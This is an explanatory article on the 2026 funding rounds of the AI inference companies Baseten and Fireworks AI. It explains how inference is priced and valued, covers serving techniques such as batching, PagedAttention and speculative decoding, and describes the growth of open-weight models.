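# The 2026 valuations of Baseten and Fireworks and the demand for AI inference

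## What inference companies sell and how investors price them

Baseten and Fireworks AI are California startups that run AI models for other companies. By late May 2026, The Information had reported a valuation of $11 billion for Baseten, and Bloomberg's *Fireworks AI In Talks for Funding at $15 Billion Valuation* (2026) had reported $15 billion for Fireworks AI. Both outlets cited unnamed sources, and neither deal had closed. Both deals closed that summer at higher valuations. In June, Baseten announced that it had sold shares at valuations of up to $13 billion, and in July, Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Raises a $1.5 Billion Series D* (2026) reported a final valuation of $17.5 billion.

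Baseten, a San Francisco company founded in 2019, rents out computing capacity and the software that keeps AI models running on it. Its chief executive, Tuhin Srivastava, told Fortune (2025) that it lays "the train tracks so the models can run." Its customers include the coding tool Cursor and two medical AI companies, Abridge and OpenEvidence. Fireworks, founded in 2022 and run by Lin Qiao, competes directly with Baseten, and its customers also include Cursor, along with Uber and Shopify. *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reports that Fireworks works more with interfaces through which a customer's program calls a customised model, while Baseten works more on setting up and running models that customers bring.

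### Running a model

AI models need computing power for training and inference. In training, the developer feeds the model data and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In inference, the finished model responds to what users send it. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model, and its cost rises with use.

Text models read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and providers charge by the token. They charge less for input, the text that the customer sends, than for output, the text that the model writes. On Fireworks AI's current price list, a million tokens of input to the Chinese model GLM 5.3 cost $1.40 and a million tokens of output cost $4.40. Input that the system has recently processed and still holds in memory ("cached" input) costs 26 cents per million tokens. An example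 request in Fireworks AI's documentation has 8,000 fresh input tokens, 50,000 cached ones and 2,000 output tokens, which comes to 3.3 cents. An app that sends five of these requests a second spends $9.90 a minute, or about $14,000 a day.

Inference providers mostly serve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run within the terms of the licence. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs only through its developer or partners the developer has chosen. Because rivals can download the same open-weight models, a provider has to win customers on speed, reliability and price, or by offering post-training. Post-training is further training of an existing model, often on the customer's own data, to suit it to a particular task. Fireworks emphasises this service, and reports in *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* that more than 95% of the tokens it serves come from models specialised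 on customers' data.

Suppose a doctor types a question into an app whose maker uses Baseten. The app sends the text to Baseten's gateway, which checks that the request carries a valid key. Routing software then picks a group of machines and, within it, one running copy of the model, called a replica. The replica sits in the memory of one or more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. It generates the answer, which returns to the app by the same route. According to Baseten's documentation, routing takes negligible time compared with running the model for most requests.

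Keeping the right number of replicas is harder. Baseten says that, by default, its software averages the load over 60 seconds and adds replicas once the average passes 70% of the target. When traffic falls, it waits 15 minutes and then removes no more than half of them at a time. A customer can save money by letting the number drop to zero, but the next request then has to wait while a machine loads the model, which can be hundreds of gigabytes.

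Baseten and Fireworks both lease their computing capacity, according to Renbarger and Weber. Baseten said in June that it was running on 87 clusters of machines across 18 clouds. An inference provider pays for chips by time but charges customers by whatever unit they have agreed to, so the contract determines which of them pays for the hours when a leased chip sits idle.

### Who pays for an idle chip

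Most customers start with "serverless" inference, in which they share a pool of chips and pay only for the tokens they use. The provider bears the whole cost of idle chips and in return promises less. FinOps Foundation's *Navigating GenAI Capacity Options*, a guide for people who manage cloud budgets, warns that shared capacity, at least on the big clouds, comes with no performance guarantee and can slow down at peak hours. Fireworks charges half price for jobs that don't need an immediate answer, and on some models it takes 30% off for traffic that it may drop when capacity runs short. These discounts presumably help to fill chips that would otherwise sit idle.

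A customer with steadier traffic can rent dedicated machines by the hour. Fireworks charges $8 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and $13 for the newer B200, billed by the second regardless of how many tokens the machine produces. Fireworks AI's *Billing & scaling* warns that these costs accumulate even when no requests arrive. If an H100 stays on but does useful work for only one hour in three, the customer pays $24 per useful hour. By default, Fireworks shuts down an unused deployment after an hour. Fireworks then bears the cost of the idle chip unless another customer rents it.

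Baseten assures customers in *Pricing built for growth* that they do not pay for idle time, but that seems to hold only for customers who let their models shut down completely. Its technical documentation describes keeping at least one replica ready as accepting a higher cost for more speed, which a business whose users expect an instant reply will often want to do.

The third arrangement is reserved capacity under contract. The customer commits in advance, typically for a year, and gets guaranteed chips at a lower hourly price. Fireworks AI's *Reserved capacity* states that billing continues to the end of the term whether or not the customer uses the machines. The FinOps Foundation gives the example of a team that reserves capacity for a month and uses 15% of it at the busiest moment, so at least 85% of what it paid for is wasted. Reservations suit workloads that run around the clock but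 are a poor fit for those that peak in office hours and stop at night, because the customer has to reserve enough for the peak.

Fireworks also lets customers reserve a set amount of spending per minute on the shared machines. According to Fireworks AI, a customer who reserves $10 a minute and uses $12 worth of tokens in one minute pays ordinary rates for the extra $2. If the customer uses only $4 worth, they lose the remaining $6 because it doesn't carry over to the next minute.

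The provider must still pay for all the chips it leases, including any that its customers have not reserved or switched on. Whether the business makes money therefore depends heavily on utilisation, the share of paid-for chip time spent on work that customers pay for.

### From one month's revenue to a valuation

A startup whose sales double in a few months gains little by quoting last year's revenue, so it multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve. A $50 million month becomes $600 million a year, which is the annualised figure for March 2026 in *Baseten*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that estimates the finances of private companies. Anthropic uses a slightly different formula, according to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). It multiplies the last 28 days of usage sales by 13 and adds a month of subscription sales multiplied by 12.

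Most of the money in an annualised revenue figure is money the company has not yet received. For example, a company that takes in $20 million in January, $35 million in February and $50 million in March has received $105 million, but it can truthfully report annualised revenue of $600 million by multiplying March's revenue by 12. To collect that much over a year, it needs to average $50 million a month.

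Companies often call this number ARR, which usually stands for annual recurring revenue, but "recurring" is a poor description of an inference company's revenue. The measure comes from subscription software, where, according to The Information, ARR is typically the past month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12 and gives investors some reassurance that customers will stay. Customers who pay per token have made no commitment for the next month. They can rewrite their apps to use fewer tokens or switch to another provider of the same open-weight model. Carta's *How Founders Should Talk About Revenue and Commitments* lists usage revenue as revenue that is not recurring and comments, "No guarantee this is happening next month!"

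Lily Lyman, a partner at the venture firm Underscore VC, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies' revenue is real and important, but that it doesn't signal lasting value the way annual recurring revenue (ARR) did when software contracts were so hard to win. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst described Anthropic's sales, which also depend heavily on usage, as looking "repeatable but not necessarily contractual." Revenue from a one-year reservation is more accurately called "recurring" than revenue from tokens bought as needed, but neither Baseten nor Fireworks separated the two when announcing its summer round. Fireworks used "ARR" in the title of its announcement and the more accurate "annualized revenue run rate" in the text.

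The valuation in a funding headline is normally post-money, meaning the price of one new share times all the shares that exist once the deal is done. If a company with 100 million shares sells 10 million new ones at $100 each, it raises $1 billion and is valued at $11 billion (110 million shares at $100). The Information reported that Baseten held talks in the spring to raise $1 billion at a valuation of $11 billion "including the money", which implies $10 billion before the investment and a stake of about 9% for the new investors. Orrick, Fireworks' law firm, confirms in *Fireworks AI Closes Over $1.5 Billion in Series D Funding* (2026) that Fireworks' $17.5 billion valuation is also post-money.

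Fireworks' $17.5 billion valuation is the price investors paid per share multiplied by all of the company's shares, although they bought only $1.505 billion worth. A company can also sell shares at two prices in one round, as Baseten did in June and again in December, and the headline may then give only the higher one. Webrazzi's *Baseten, 30 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 3 milyar dolar yatırım aldı* (2026) gives the valuation as $30 billion in its title, although Baseten sold part of that round at $26 billion. Investors call a private company worth $10 billion or more a decacorn because it is worth at least ten times the $1 billion that makes a "unicorn".

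Investors compare valuations by dividing each one by the company's annualised revenue to get a revenue multiple. Fireworks had just passed $1 billion of annualised revenue when it closed its round at a $17.5 billion valuation, which gives a multiple of about 17.5, the figure in Sacra's *Fireworks AI*. Revenue multiples treat a dollar of sales as equal at every company, even though one company may have to pay half of it to the owner of the chips.

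Gross margin measures that difference as the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for these companies is mostly rented chips. A company with $100 of sales and $50 of direct costs has a gross margin of 50%. Sacra puts Fireworks' margin at about 50%, against 70% or more for a typical subscription software business. At 50%, a price of 17.5 times revenue is 35 times gross profit. At the same revenue multiple, a software company with a 70% margin would cost 25 times gross profit. Sacra reports that Fireworks has told investors it is aiming for 60%, partly through better utilisation of its chips. If it reached 60% with no change in sales or price, investors would be paying about 29 times gross profit.

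## 2019 to 2024: the two startups, a price war and cheaper serving

For its first three years, Baseten sold a toolkit for building applications around machine-learning models rather than inference. Tuhin Srivastava, Amir Haghighat and Philip Howes started the company at the end of 2019, after working together at Gumroad, a website where creators sell their work. According to the press release in BigDATAwire's *ML Toolkit Baseten Raises $20M Series A* (2022), Srivastava and Howes were data scientists there and had to learn general software engineering before they could use machine learning to catch fraud. They built Baseten so that other data scientists wouldn't have to do the same. Baseten's *Announcing our Series A* describes a toolkit that let customers put a model online, connect it to company data and build a screen for colleagues by dragging and dropping the parts.

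In April 2022, Baseten opened the toolkit to the public and announced $20 million of funding, $8 million from a seed round and $12 million from a Series A. (Venture rounds after the seed are named in alphabetical order.) The venture firm Greylock led the Series A and co-led the seed round. The product had users, including the membership site Patreon, but Srivastava told Forbes in March 2024 that revenue had been "basically zero" until the end of 2022.

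Baseten changed its plan because of the excitement over ChatGPT. Srivastava said the company learned in 2023 that inference was its biggest market, "so we basically chopped everything and refocused solely on it." Revenue rose to the mid single-digit millions of dollars, with about 25 employees and no sales team. In March 2024, Baseten's *Announcing our Series B* reported another $40 million, in a round led by IVP and Spark Capital, and Forbes's unnamed source put the valuation at more than $200 million. If revenue was about $5 million, investors paid at least 40 times revenue, more than twice the multiple for Fireworks in 2026. Forbes also warned that the new plan would leave Baseten with little to run if closed models such as GPT and Claude came to dominate the market.

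Fireworks started closer to its current business. Lin Qiao had led work at Meta on PyTorch, free software that many AI researchers use to write and train models, and her team grew from five engineers to more than 300, according to Contrary Research's profile of Fireworks AI. She founded Fireworks in 2022 with six others. Sequoia Capital, one of the company's main investors, writes in *Fireworks* that the founding team came from Google as well as Meta's PyTorch group. The founders first planned a cloud service for all kinds of PyTorch models and turned to generative AI after ChatGPT appeared, according to Summify's summary of an interview with Qiao. Qiao told Sequoia Capital that Meta's inference system handled more than five trillion inferences a day but took five years to build. She wanted Fireworks to cut that time to weeks or days for everyone else.

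TechCrunch (2024) reported that Fireworks raised its first $25 million in 2022, in a round led by the venture firm Benchmark. The company did not announce the round until March 2024, so some histories date it to that year. In July 2024 it raised $52 million more at a valuation of $552 million, according to Bloomberg's *Sequoia, Nvidia Back Startup Fireworks AI at $552 Million Valuation* (2024). Sequoia led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD joined it. Fireworks then had 27 employees, and its customers included DoorDash and Verizon. Qiao said the valuation was four times the previous one, which implies an earlier valuation of about $138 million. At the end of 2024, the latest known valuations of Baseten and Fireworks totaled roughly three-quarters of a billion dollars.

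### The price war of 2023

Both companies needed good models that they were free to run, and these became available in 2023. Meta released Llama 2 in July under a licence that allowed most commercial use. On 11 August, Together AI, a rival provider, announced price cuts of up to 80% in *Faster inference enables up to 5x price reduction on Together API* (2023). It now charged $3 per million tokens for Llama 2 and other models with between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and 20 cents for those with 3 to 7 billion. Together AI attributed the cuts to faster software, which let each chip handle more requests.

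Prices fell more steeply in December, when the French company Mistral released Mixtral, an open-weight model that outscored OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on several benchmarks. Providers rushed to offer it, and new prices appeared every few hours. Patel and Nishball (2023) recorded the prices on 18 December in *Inference Race To The Bottom*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Provider of Mixtral | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
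|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $0.65 | $1.96 |
| Fireworks | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Together AI | free | $0.60 |
| Perplexity | $0.14 | $0.56 |
| neets.ai | not given | $0.55 |
| Anyscale | not given | $0.50 |
| DeepInfra | not given | $0.27 |
| OpenRouter | free | free |

Fireworks was the first of these discounters, and within days DeepInfra was charging 83% less for output. Customers' obvious alternative, GPT-3.5 Turbo, cost $1.00 for input and $2.00 for output, and Patel and Nishball judged it cheaper to run than Mixtral. They concluded that every company offering Mixtral was losing money and that "serving purely open models is completely commoditized." Anyone could rent chips and install free serving software, so a firm that did nothing else had no advantage. Patel and Nishball expected firms to do better if they also helped customers fine-tune models on their own data, the service that Fireworks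 now emphasises.

Patel and Nishball found that some of the cheap offers limited use so strictly that a customer could barely test the service. They also accused some of the cheapest providers of lowering Mixtral's quality by compressing it carelessly. A later SemiAnalysis article took a milder view of the losses. It still described many firms as losing money on Mixtral, but estimated that Mistral, Together AI and Fireworks were breaking even or making a slight profit.

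Prices continued to fall in 2024 but did not converge. Late that year DeepInfra charged $2.70 per million tokens, for both input and output, to run Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model. SambaNova, which designs its own chips, charged $5 for input and $10 for output and produced 132 tokens per second, according to *Prices Tumble*, a newsletter item on the price cuts. Some buyers would evidently pay nearly four times as much for faster output from the same model. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* also found wide price gaps between providers of identical models, where one would expect nearly uniform prices.

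The most quoted figure from the period is the venture firm a16z's estimate that the price of model output of a given quality had fallen a thousandfold in three years. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could score 42 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small Llama model matched that score for 6 cents. The drop reflects both cheaper serving and better small models. The Llama model has about 3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so it would have been far cheaper to run even if nobody had improved the serving software.

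The skepticism of December 2023 about inference providers persisted after that month's prices had changed. Activant Capital, an investment firm, noted that many people saw the market as a race to the bottom, with providers reselling standard hardware as tokens at ever lower prices. In *Boom Times for Inference Providers?*, Mandaro and Palazzolo recalled in 2026 that reporters at The Information had kept hearing doubts about Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI less than a year earlier.

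### What a million tokens costs to produce

Whether a price loses money depends on the cost of the chip and how many tokens come out of it:

**cost per million tokens = hourly chip price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × utilisation)**

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. "Tokens per second" means the chip's total output for all users, which engineers call throughput. It differs from the speed that any one user sees.

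As a hypothetical example, a chip that rents for $3 an hour and produces 5,000 tokens per second makes 18 million tokens an hour. If the provider sells all of the chip's time, a million tokens cost about $0.17 to produce. If better software doubles the speed to 10,000 tokens per second, the cost falls to about $0.08. If the provider then sells only half the chip's time, the cost rises back to about $0.17.

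The formula also shows how far apart the Mixtral prices were. Patel and Nishball assumed that a provider ran the model on two Nvidia H100 chips at $1.95 an hour each, or $3.90 for the pair. Ignoring any income from input, a provider charging Fireworks' $1.60 had to sell 677 output tokens per second around the clock to cover the cost of the chips, while one charging DeepInfra's 27 cents had to sell about 4,000.

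A provider can negotiate the rent, but its engineers mostly work on raising tokens per second. The possible gains are very large because a chip running a language model in the simplest way spends most of its time waiting.

### From the prompt to the answer

A model handles a request in two phases. In the prompt phase it processes all the input tokens at once and produces the first token of the answer. In the generation phase it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains why the generation phase wastes so much of the chip's computing capacity. For each token, the chip has to move all the model's parameters from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The circuits finish the arithmetic quickly, then sit idle while the chip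 fetches the parameters again for the next token.

Kwon and colleagues used the example of a 13-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 26 gigabytes. The chip can read about 1,550 gigabytes per second, so each pass through the model takes at least a sixtieth of a second, and a user with the chip to themselves gets at most about 60 tokens per second. At the illustrative rent of $3 an hour, that is about $14 per million tokens, more than 80 times the figure in the example above.

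The first saving comes from the KV cache, or attention cache, a basic technique that every serving system uses. When a model produces a token, a mechanism called attention compares the current position in the text with every earlier one. This requires two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a "key" and a "value". These don't change once the model has computed them, so the chip stores them instead of computing them again. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 500. Without the cache, the model would have to process 1,000 tokens to write the first token of the answer, 1,001 to write the second and so on, about 625,000 in all. With the cache, it processes about 1,500.

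But the cache takes up a lot of memory. In the 13-billion-parameter OPT model that Kwon and colleagues studied, each token needs about 800 kilobytes, because the cache stores two lists of 5,120 numbers for it in each of 40 layers, at two bytes per number. A request of 2,048 tokens, the longest the model accepts, needs 1.6 gigabytes. With the model's 26 gigabytes of parameters loaded, the A100 has about 12 gigabytes left for caches, enough for seven full-length requests.

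### Sharing the chip among users

The number of requests that fit in memory matters because of batching, probably the most important technique of all. All users of a model share the same parameters, so a chip that processes several requests together can fetch the parameters once and produce a token for each request. This eases the limit set by memory speed. On the same A100, with seven full-length requests in the batch, each pass reads 26 gigabytes of parameters and about 11 gigabytes of caches. That allows at most about 290 tokens per second in total, nearly five times what a single user would get, and cuts the illustrative cost from $14 to less than $3.

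Early systems collected a group of requests and ran the whole group until the longest answer was complete. If four answers have 50, 100, 200 and 1,000 tokens, the group takes up 4,000 slots over 1,000 passes but uses only 1,350 of them, or 34%. Continuous batching updates the batch after every pass, so finished requests leave and new ones take their places after waiting for a single pass. Kwon and colleagues credit this kind of scheduling with a significant increase in throughput. Orca, a research system they compared with their own, already used it, so the gains they measured over Orca came on top of those from continuous batching.

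Batching also favours providers with many customers. SemiAnalysis calculated that anyone serving Mixtral at its original precision needed to process at least 64 requests at once to make a profit, and a provider with little traffic can't fill a batch that size. Patel and Nishball thought OpenAI's strong margins on GPT-3.5 came mainly from its very large batches. They added that models built like Mixtral benefit less from large batches. Mixtral is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only two of several blocks of parameters. For a single user the chip can leave most of the model unread, but the tokens in a large batch together use all the blocks, so the chip has to read the whole model.

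Once providers were batching continuously, the size of the cache limited how many requests they could run at once. Systems before 2023 kept each request's cache in one unbroken block of memory. Because an answer's length can't be known in advance, they reserved enough for the longest possible one. A request that stopped after 300 tokens used 240 megabytes of its 1.6 gigabytes, and other requests couldn't use the rest. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in existing systems held actual tokens.

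Their remedy, PagedAttention, borrows an old idea from operating systems. It divides the cache into small blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens, and assigns a request a new block only when its last one is full. A table records where each request's blocks are, so the blocks can be anywhere in memory. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that the small blocks fit into fragmented memory that a single large cache could not use. If a block holds 16 tokens, a request wastes at most 15 places.

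Kwon and colleagues built this into a free serving program called vLLM. In 2023 it delivered two to four times the throughput of Orca and Nvidia's FasterTransformer at the same latency (the time users wait). This gain fits the waste they had found, because a system that goes from using 20% or 38% of its cache memory to nearly all of it can hold 2.6 to 5 times as many tokens.

Paging also slows attention, because the program that computes it must look up scattered blocks. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) measured the slowdown in two widely used attention libraries. In the prompt phase, paging slowed the attention step by up to 37% in one library and 42% in the other. In the generation phase, the paper reported a slowdown for only one library, of at most 12%. Attention is only part of the work, so these slowdowns reduced the benefit of larger batches without cancelling it.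 They also show that a careful engineer could still improve on the standard method a year after it appeared.

### Smaller numbers and guessed tokens

Engineers can also reduce the amount of data the chip has to read. Trained models usually store each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes). Quantisation rounds the parameters to 8 bits or even 4, which shrinks the 13-billion-parameter model from 26 gigabytes to 13 or 6.5. Each pass is then faster, and more memory is free for caches. Recent chips also do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits. However, rounding too coarsely makes the model's answers worse.

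In March 2024 Baseten published a post titled "33% faster LLM inference with FP8 quantization", according to Plushcap, an index of company blogs. FP8 is an 8-bit number format. If throughput also rose by a third, the cost per token would fall by a quarter. Fireworks AI reported much larger figures that year, with about 3.7 times the throughput of vLLM using 16-bit numbers and about 8 times using 8-bit numbers. But it used a different model for each test, so the difference between the two figures can't be attributed to precision alone.

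In 2023, Patel and Nishball expected 8-bit inference to work without hurting quality but doubted that 4-bit whole numbers would work for very large models. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips support a 4-bit floating-point format in hardware, which handles a mix of large and small values better. Fireworks AI's *FireAttention V4* reports more than 250 tokens per second using this format on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. That is the speed a user sees, so it can't be used directly in the cost formula.

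Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes without changing the model. A much smaller model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass, which takes hardly longer than producing one token because the chip has spare computing capacity. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own, so each pass yields at least one token.

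*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives a rule for accepting the small model's guesses and proves that the resulting text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the small model gave its guess a probability of 50%. The system always accepts the guess if the large model gives that token 50% or more, and accepts it four times out of five (40 ÷ 50) if the large model gives it only 40%. After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model rated as less likely than the large model did.

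The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If each guess has the same chance *α* of passing, and the small model makes *γ* guesses at a time, one pass of the large model yields on average

**(1 − *α*^(*γ*+1)) ÷ (1 − *α*)** tokens.

With five guesses, each with an 80% chance of being accepted, the large model produces an average of 3.69 tokens per pass. The chip does 1.63 times as much arithmetic per token, because it discards the work on rejected guesses. If each run of the small model takes 5% as long as a run of the large one, the speed-up falls from 3.69 times to 2.95. In 2022 Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters.

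Later work improved the guesses by training the small model to imitate the large one. *Inference Optimization of Foundation Models on AI Accelerators* (2024), a survey, cites further speed-ups of 10% to 45% from this training. Some methods need no second model. For example, the large model can draft with some of its own layers switched off. The technique is still current for reasoning models, which write long passages of working before they answer. *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference with Sparse Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025) makes the same trade of extra arithmetic for fewer reads from memory.

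Speculative decoding helps only while the chip has spare computing capacity, and a large batch uses that up. It therefore does more for the speed a user sees than for the cost per token on a busy chip. It also depends on predictable text. When Patel and Nishball tested Together AI's service in 2023, they got about 170 tokens per second on a very predictable passage with the randomness setting at zero, and about 80 on difficult requests with a higher setting. They took the gap as a sign that the company was using speculative decoding.

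Speculative decoding works unusually well for code editing because most of an edited file is the same as the original. Leviathan and colleagues had already suggested copying guesses from the user's text in such cases. According to Contrary Research, Cursor reported about 1,000 tokens per second with Fireworks' version, 13 times as fast as a standard Llama model with 70 billion parameters. This is a customer's figure for one favourable task, and it is far above the two to three times speedup in the original paper.

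### Repeated prompts, separate machines and shared models

Much of what customers send is text they have sent before. An app may put the same page of instructions in front of every question, and a chatbot resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the provider keeps the attention cache from last time, the model can skip the prompt phase for the repeated part, which saves arithmetic and shortens the wait for the first token. This works only for text at the start of a prompt, because the stored numbers for each token depend on everything before it, so changing the first word makes the whole cache useless.

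Paged memory makes sharing easier because two requests can point to the same blocks. In 2023 Kwon and colleagues measured memory savings of up to 55% from sharing when the system explored several versions of an answer to one prompt. Reuse across separate requests can also save money. At today's prices, the example request in Fireworks' documentation costs 3.3 cents, but it would cost 9 cents if none of its input were cached.

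The two phases can also interfere with each other when they share a chip. Reading a prompt keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while generation mostly waits for data from memory. If one user pastes in a long document, other users' half-written answers may stall while the chip reads it. Some providers therefore run each phase on its own group of machines and copy the attention cache from the prompt machines to the generation machines. This lets them choose the number and type of chips for each phase separately, but they have to move a lot of data quickly (1.6 gigabytes for a full-length prompt in the OPT example).

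Fireworks already listed this technique among its methods in its launch post, *Fast, Affordable, Customizable Gen AI Platform*, which dates from the Llama 2 period. Plushcap's index lists an October 2025 Baseten post titled "How Baseten achieved 2x faster inference with NVIDIA Dynamo". Dynamo, Nvidia's free software for coordinating inference across many machines, can split the phases, but it can also send requests to the machine that already holds the right cache. Prompt reuse may therefore have contributed as much to the doubling as splitting the phases did.

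Fine-tuning can waste chips in a different way. A customer may want a hundred versions of one model, each for a different task and with little traffic. Giving every version its own chip would leave most of the chips idle. A method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additions, called an adapter. Where the model has a table of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, LoRA trains two smaller tables, 5,120 by 16 and 16 by 5,120, and adds their product to the original. Together, the smaller tables hold 0.6% as many numbers as the original. One chip can then hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters, and can batch requests for different versions together.

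A Baseten post from July 2024 explains how to serve 10,000 fine-tuned models from one chip, and that September a post on Fireworks AI's blog promised "100x cost-efficiency". A hundredfold saving is easy to reach on paper. If 100 little-used models each occupy a chip that costs $3 an hour, moving them all to one chip cuts the hourly bill from $300 to $3. The saving shrinks as traffic grows, and sharing saves nothing for a model busy enough to fill a chip by itself. Cresta, which makes AI software for call centres, runs thousands of adapters on one base model, according to Contrary Research. Cresta reported costs up to 100 times lower than GPT-4's on some workloads, but that compares a small tuned model with a large closed one and doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a chip.

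### Free software and the companies' own

Most of these techniques are available to anyone. According to PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion*, vLLM offers efficient cache management, continuous batching, speculative decoding, quantisation and serving across several machines. SGLang, another free serving program, has many of the same features. Nvidia says both include FlashInfer, a library of fast attention programs that began as a university project. Nvidia also provides its own software, TensorRT-LLM, for running language models on its chips.

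Baseten builds openly on this work. Sacra's profile of Fireworks AI describes Baseten's product as a configurable layer of optimisations over TensorRT, SGLang and vLLM. Sarah Guo, who has invested in every Baseten round, wrote in 2025 that its optimisations become features that customers can adjust, "not hoarded secrets." She saw the company competing on results, infrastructure and reliability. That would mean the serving techniques are largely shared, and customers pay Baseten to combine them well and keep the service running.

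Fireworks makes a stronger claim to technology of its own. Its main piece is FireAttention, a set of GPU programs for computing attention, which Sequoia calls proprietary. A second product, FireOptimizer, tunes speed and quality to each customer's traffic. Fireworks also presents its system for running many LoRA adapters as its own product, although LoRA is a published method. Sacra argues that FireAttention and FireOptimizer let the company earn more than it would by just reselling chip time.

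The evidence that Fireworks' software was faster comes mainly from Fireworks. In its launch post, the company claimed three times the maximum throughput of vLLM on eight A100 chips, with a limit on how long users had to wait, and in its 2024 tests it measured the advantages of 3.7 and 8 times mentioned above. Both comparisons were with early versions of vLLM. Volunteers and companies have kept improving the free programs since then, and Snowflake, a data company, has released an add-on to make vLLM faster. Sacra warns that Fireworks' advantage will shrink unless its software improves faster than the free alternatives.

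New models do create new opportunities to optimize serving. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, reduces computation on long texts by comparing each token with only the 16 most relevant blocks of 128 tokens, or 2,048 tokens in all. The selected blocks vary between requests, so the chip has to read from scattered places in memory, which can easily cancel the theoretical saving. Fireworks AI's *Optimizing MiniMax M3 Sparse Attention on NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a program that the company's engineers wrote for this one model on one generation of chips.

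## January 2025 to April 2026: open models, coding tools and faster growth

Each good open-weight model also gives customers a reason to use an inference provider, and many such models, a lot of them Chinese, came out in quick succession in 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to more than 300 models. Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of a week's tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. By late 2025, open-weight models from all countries handled about a third of tokens. Their use jumped when models such as DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 came out and didn't fall back afterwards, so developers were probably putting them into products rather than just trying them.

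Developers also stopped relying on one family of models. Two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-weight tokens in late 2024, but a year later no single model had more than a quarter. This presumably helped Baseten and Fireworks, because a customer who may want a different model in three months has less reason to hire engineers to run the current one.

OpenRouter is a narrow sample, though, and its staff wrote the study with a16z. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles 5% to 10% of the world's AI tokens and leans towards startups and experiments. OpenRouter doesn't host models that customers have tuned, which make up nearly all of Fireworks' traffic. Token counts also make open-weight models look stronger than revenue does. Activant found revenue concentrating sharply in closed models, and OpenRouter's users tended to pick the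 most capable model they could get even when a cheaper one was just as good.

### How far the open models trailed

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. It put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and, in May 2026, at four months for the period since January. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

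The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found a longer lag. It judged in April that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The choice of tests explains part of the difference, since CAISI found a wider gap on benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out than on those it had published. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that testers often reach Chinese models through outside providers, and that a provider that serves a model badly lowers its score, which makes the lag look longer.

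For many business tasks, a lag of four or even eight months hardly matters. A model that could sort support tickets well last autumn can still do it, and the customer may care more about price and control. Baseten argued in September 2025 that growing apps needed cheaper serving, a choice of where the model runs and machines isolated from other customers, and that the companies behind them could get all three only by training their own models or tuning open ones.

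Companies that wanted a large open model had few Western ones to choose from. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes Meta's Llama 4 models of April 2025 as severely lacking and notes that Google's Gemma 3 had at most 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2.5. Axios reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had sharply narrowed the gap between open and closed models, while in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

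### More tokens for each task

Demand also rose because each task came to use more tokens. On 5 December 2024 OpenAI released the full version of o1, the first widely adopted reasoning model. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this takes up chip time like any other output. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) compared models on 944 programming problems with nearly identical prompts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote substantially more tokens than the models that answered directly.

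Agents increase token use by calling the model repeatedly. An agent calls the model to choose an action, carries it out (opening a file or running a test, for example), adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a session with Cursor's coding agent might take about 50 turns.

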